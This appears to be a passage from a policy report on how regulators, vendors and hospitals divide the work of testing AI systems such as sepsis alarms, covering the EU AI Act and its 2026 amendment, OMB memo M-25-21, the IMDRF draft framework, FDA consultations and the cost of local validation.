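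According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, regulators should presume that a system complies with the relevant data governance measure if it was trained and tested on data reflecting its intended setting. The presumption covers how the provider chose its data, not how well the system works. A system could therefore qualify despite doing badly in those tests, or do well in a local test but not qualify because its training data came from elsewhere.

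Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, test data must meet quality criteria even if a developer builds a high-risk AI system without training a model, for example by writing its rules by hand. In that case, the criteria apply only to the test data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept this rule.

Other articles deal with performance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after release. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor how the system operates and, if it controls the inputs, make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It doesn't have to estimate the system's sensitivity on its own cases before using it, so a hospital could meet its duties without knowing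 how many patients with sepsis its alarm will miss.

### Postponed rules and missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the new date is December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act. These include employment, education, migration and biometrics, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate, such as many medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

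Even then, the rules won't cover every system in use. Under Article 111, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly, though separate provisions apply to public authorities. Exempting older systems makes sense for machines that do the same job every year, but an AI system can get worse without any change to its design, so an old alarm could become less accurate and stay outside the rules.

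The standards matter because the Act gives few numbers. It doesn't specify how many test cases are enough, or what accuracy is appropriate for a sepsis alarm. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, only one such standard had appeared, covering quality management, and the others were still in development. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template.

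For medical devices, the final duties are even less certain. The European Union amendment lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including those on data and accuracy, where another product law provides equivalent or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to say which requirements this affects. This could spare manufacturers from documenting the same test twice, but it could also remove a useful requirement if the Commission decides too readily that a general device rule is equivalent to a specific one about AI.

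The amendment's new Article 4a could make local testing easier. To find out whether a hiring tool treats ethnic groups equally, an employer needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, which European privacy law protects as sensitive data. The Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to deployers when using the data is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It doesn't require anyone to look for bias, and it forbids those who use the data from giving other parties access. On a strict reading, an employer couldn't rely on this permission to give the data to an outside testing firm, even if that firm had more skill and less of a stake in the result.

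### Testing rules for US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) focuses on what an AI system does in use. Its memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A sepsis alarm in a hospital for military veterans would probably count. Before deploying such a system, federal agencies must test it in a way that reflects the real-world outcomes they expect. They must also assess its impact, monitor it and provide suitable human oversight. OMB gave agencies a year to comply.

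Under the memo, an agency that can't see the vendor's source code, model or data must still test the system. It can, for example, send the system queries and observe the answers, or give test data to the vendor and get the results back. The impact assessment must also consider whether the data behind the system suit its purpose, but this is one part of the assessment.

Agencies usually do better to query the system themselves than to give the vendor their test cases to run. An agency that hands over its test cases can't safely reuse them, and has to trust that the vendor tested the same version that staff will use. If an agency has no other option, it could withhold the correct answers and score the output itself, then repeat part of the test on new cases once the system is running in its offices.

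The rules bind only federal agencies and don't set a pass mark, but they make the organisation that will use a system responsible for testing it. A city council or private hospital could put the same requirement in its purchasing policy without waiting for a new law.

### Medical device regulators

Regulators of medical devices have long asked for evidence that a product works as intended. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, is now extending this approach to AI in its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), dated April 7. The draft is neither regulation nor guidance, so manufacturers are not legally required to follow it, but national regulators may adopt parts of it.

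The draft separates external validation of a model from clinical evaluation, which covers the whole device that contains the model, along with its intended users and their workflow. A sepsis model might pass external validation while the alarm built on it fails clinical evaluation because its alerts reach nurses too late. The draft therefore recommends that manufacturers consider testing the "human-AI team" when a device supports a person's decision. Depending on the risk, suitable methods range from studies of old records, silent trials and simulations to prospective studies where the device will be used.

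IMDRF warns that even when information about the training data is available, manufacturers may find that general-purpose models are typically not trained on data representative of the patients or the clinical use. A manufacturer that builds a discharge-summary tool on a large language model may therefore learn from a perfect disclosure only that the model's training data doesn't match the tool's use. The draft suggests fine-tuning as one way to reduce the mismatch, along with safeguards such as human oversight. Neither shows that the finished tool is accurate, so the manufacturer would still have to test it on discharge notes like those it will summarise.

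The draft also suggests local validation when the available data leave out part of the intended population. For example, a manufacturer that can't reasonably get enough cases from a remote community should tell users about the gap and consider measures such as extra local tests or cautious labelling. This is more realistic than requiring a large sample from every group, but it could leave the testing to the clinics with the fewest staff unless the manufacturer pays for it.

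The draft calls for checks at installation that suit the risk. A test on the site's old records, together with control data, may be enough for a simple device, while a device in a complicated workflow may need a trial period with close human oversight. The manufacturer might also adjust the device's settings within a range it has already validated, which the draft calls customisation, or retrain the model on local data, which it calls localisation. A hospital should ask which of these the manufacturer has done, because changing an alert threshold leaves the model's ranking of patients unchanged, while retraining can change every score.

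The draft's proposed labelling lists measured performance, results for subgroups, and the conditions and datasets used in testing before sale, but has no separate entry for training data. The list isn't exhaustive, and elsewhere the draft calls for manufacturers to keep detailed records of where their data came from so that they can trace errors. This division seems sensible, because a nurse deciding whether to trust an alert needs to know how it performs on similar patients, while an engineer investigating a fault may need the training records.

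Some of the draft's wording could allow weak tests. It describes external validation partly as testing on a dataset "separate from training data". A randomly held-back share of the original images would fit that phrase, and such a split made the hip fracture detector look far better than it was. The draft also accepts that regulators may sometimes apply results from one country to another when patients, diseases and medical practice are documented as similar. That could spare patients and researchers a needless trial. However, the documents may omit features that matter, such as the time it takes to get blood counts, which differed among the four American sepsis sites.

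### The FDA's two requests for advice

In September 2025, the US FDA asked the public how to measure the real-world performance of AI medical devices. Its questions covered performance measures, data sources, signs of declining performance, responses to those signs, and how clinicians interact with the devices. The agency said that current evaluations rely largely on old data and fixed benchmarks, which provide a baseline but can't predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The request did not impose new duties.

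The American Hospital Association replied that vendors should meet standards for measuring performance after deployment. It pointed out that hospitals may have trouble finding flaws in a model whose workings they can't see, and that small and rural hospitals often lack the staff to do so. Device makers may want to divide the work differently. Hellmeier and colleagues, most of whom work for a device maker, propose repeated local tests, which would need hospitals to supply cases and correct answers. The two positions are compatible if the vendor does most of the work and the hospital provides the cases, but they leave open who pays the hospital's staff.

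In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The agency has identified the right stages at which to collect evidence, but manufacturers don't yet have an agreed method for collecting it. A tool that writes free text can go wrong in many more ways than an ordinary sepsis alarm, which gives one score that a tester can compare with one outcome.

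### How many hospitals test, and what they have to work with

Many American hospitals already do some local testing. In Health Affairs, Paige Nong and colleagues reported that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had done so for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to test. The survey relied on the hospitals' own answers, and an evaluation could be anything from a quick look at a few hundred records to a six-month silent trial. The 61% may therefore include hospitals with only weak evidence that their models were accurate.

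Hospitals that want to rely on the manufacturer's tests often can't find the details. A 2025 review in npj Digital Medicine scored the FDA's public summaries of 1,012 AI devices for transparency, and the average was 3.3 out of 17. More than half of the summaries gave no measure of performance. The FDA's reviewers may have seen much more, so a missing figure doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. But a hospital needs the results for each patient group to reweight them for its own mix of patients.

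Testing is also a greater burden on small hospitals relative to their size, because the number of cases needed for a given precision hardly depends on how big the hospital is. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points, a hospital needs 62 patients with sepsis, or about 2,070 stays if 3% of stays involve sepsis. If two doctors each spend ten minutes labelling every record, they need 690 hours between them. If connecting the alarm, writing the contract and analysing the results take another 400 hours, the total is 1,090.

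A large hospital with 60,000 stays a year would have enough cases in under two weeks. A small one with 3,000 stays would wait about eight months and spread the same cost over a twentieth as many patients.

### Shared laboratories

Small hospitals could share some of the work. In the medical journal JAMA, Nigam Shah and colleagues proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" that would test health AI for many organisations. Singapore's pilot showed that outside firms can run such tests in other fields too. The AI Act also requires EU countries to have regulatory sandboxes, in which developers can try out systems under a regulator's supervision. According to the European Parliament, each country should have at least one running by August 2027.

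A shared laboratory saves time on the tasks it can do once for every hospital. Suppose 20 small hospitals buy the same alarm, and 300 of the 400 hours of preparation are spent on software and analysis that all of them can use. Each hospital's share of those 300 hours is 15. It still needs 100 hours to connect its own systems and 690 to label its own patients, so its total falls by about a quarter, from 1,090 hours to 805. Labelling takes the most time, and a central laboratory can't avoid it without using patients from elsewhere.

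A laboratory could still do things that a small hospital can't easily do alone, such as employ statisticians, keep test cases hidden from vendors, and compare competing products on the same patients. It could also combine results from many hospitals to find out which kinds of hospital an alarm is likely to fail in, as the comparison of nine hospitals did with Epic's first model. But buyers might come to treat the laboratory's approval as a guarantee. If its cases all come from large teaching hospitals, its approval gives a rural clinic only another external validation.

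### Who should check the vendor

A vendor has an interest in a good result, and may be able to get one without inventing numbers by choosing where to test. Suppose an alarm's sensitivity averages 80% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the vendor measures it accurately at five hospitals but publishes only the best result, the published figure will average about 89%. A favourable definition can also improve the result, as it did with Epic's first sepsis model.

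Deployers have interests of their own. The manager who chose an alarm may not want to discover that it was a bad purchase, and a hospital that helped develop one may earn money from its sales. It is therefore safer for someone who did not choose the product to score the test. Registering the test plan in advance and publishing the result, whatever it is, would make selective reporting harder for everyone.

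An outside tester isn't automatically independent either. For some high-risk systems, the European Union amendment makes the AI Office responsible for tests and assessments before sale. The Commission must entrust this work to designated bodies, which the provider pays directly. This saves public money, and the Commission can withdraw the work from a body that does it badly. But if providers can choose between testers, a tester with a reputation for strictness may lose business. Having the regulator assign the tester and set the fee would reduce the pressure to be lenient, and the provider would still pay.

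A willing tester also needs access to the system. If an organisation changes a system so much that the law treats it as the new provider, the amendment requires the original provider to offer that organisation technical access, including for testing and validation. This provision gives no such right to a hospital that uses an alarm exactly as sold, so the hospital has to negotiate access. It should refuse any licence that forbids testing, as the law school did in Ho and colleagues' example.

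### Does local testing shift the burden to the deployer?

The developer earns money from the system and knows the most about it, so it seems unfair to make every buyer find its faults. It may also be wasteful. If 1,000 small hospitals each spend 1,090 hours testing the same alarm, they spend more than a million hours in total, whereas the vendor could test it at 20 hospitals in about 22,000 hours. A rule that relied entirely on deployers might also reward careless developers, who could sell a poor product and blame customers for not checking it.

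The developer cannot supply all the evidence, because only the deployer has the local cases. Suppose the developer's studies have established beyond doubt that sensitivity averages 80% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the differences between hospitals follow a normal distribution, a new hospital can expect a sensitivity between about 64% and 96%. Testing at other hospitals will narrow this range only if it shows why hospitals differ. If the new hospital adds 62 of its own sepsis cases to this evidence, the margin of error falls from about 16 points to about 8.

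This is a good reason to test at the hospital, but the hospital need not pay for the test. The vendor could fund it, supply the software and reimburse the doctors who label the records. The hospital could then just provide the cases and agree on the definitions, while someone independent scores the results. The hospital could also make the final payment depend on the alarm reaching the threshold in the contract. A vendor confident in its product would lose little by agreeing, although a small vendor might struggle to finance tests for many customers at once.

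IMDRF's draft describes a similar division for monitoring. The manufacturer keeps legal responsibility for its device, but in practice may depend on hospitals to collect much of the data. The draft asks manufacturers to consider how to share these responsibilities and explain them to users. A contract should be more specific, stating who counts missed cases, who pays for that work and how soon the hospital must report a problem.

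The hospital doesn't need to repeat everything the developer has done. A developer can check most software faults, run tests at several sites and publish results by group before selling the system. The hospital can then spend its limited time on local data, local patients and how its staff respond. For a low-risk tool, such as one that suggests titles for internal documents, a short trial may be enough. If a hospital can't test or monitor an alarm that affects treatment, even with help, it has a good reason not to buy it yet.

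A regulator can divide the work more sensibly if it first states what it wants to know. The following table lists common questions, the evidence that would answer them, and the people who could supply it.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use personal or copyrighted material lawfully? | Sources, licences and consent records, with access to the data for checking | The developer, with checks by a regulator or auditor |
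| Had the system already seen the test cases? | A search of the training data, or a new test on fresh cases | The developer for the search; a deployer or laboratory for fresh cases |
| Does the system work outside the place where its developers built it? | External validation at several sites, including the poor results | The developer and independent researchers |
| Will it work on this site's cases? | A run on local records and a silent trial, scored against reliable labels | The deployer, with technical help from the vendor |
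| Does it work equally well for a particular group here? | Local results with enough cases from that group | The deployer, pooling cases with similar sites if necessary |
| Do staff make better decisions with it? | A test with the people who will use it, compared with their usual work | The deployer and independent researchers |
| Do patients or customers end up better off? | A randomised trial or staggered introduction that measures outcomes | Several deployers working together |
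| Does it still work? | Regular samples of recent cases with known outcomes | The deployer collects them; the developer combines results across sites |
| Why does it fail for some people? | The failed cases, together with training data, labels and system logs | The deployer and developer together |
| Might it suit a new use for which nobody has cases yet? | Training and test data, plus results from similar uses, as grounds for a cautious trial only | The developer |
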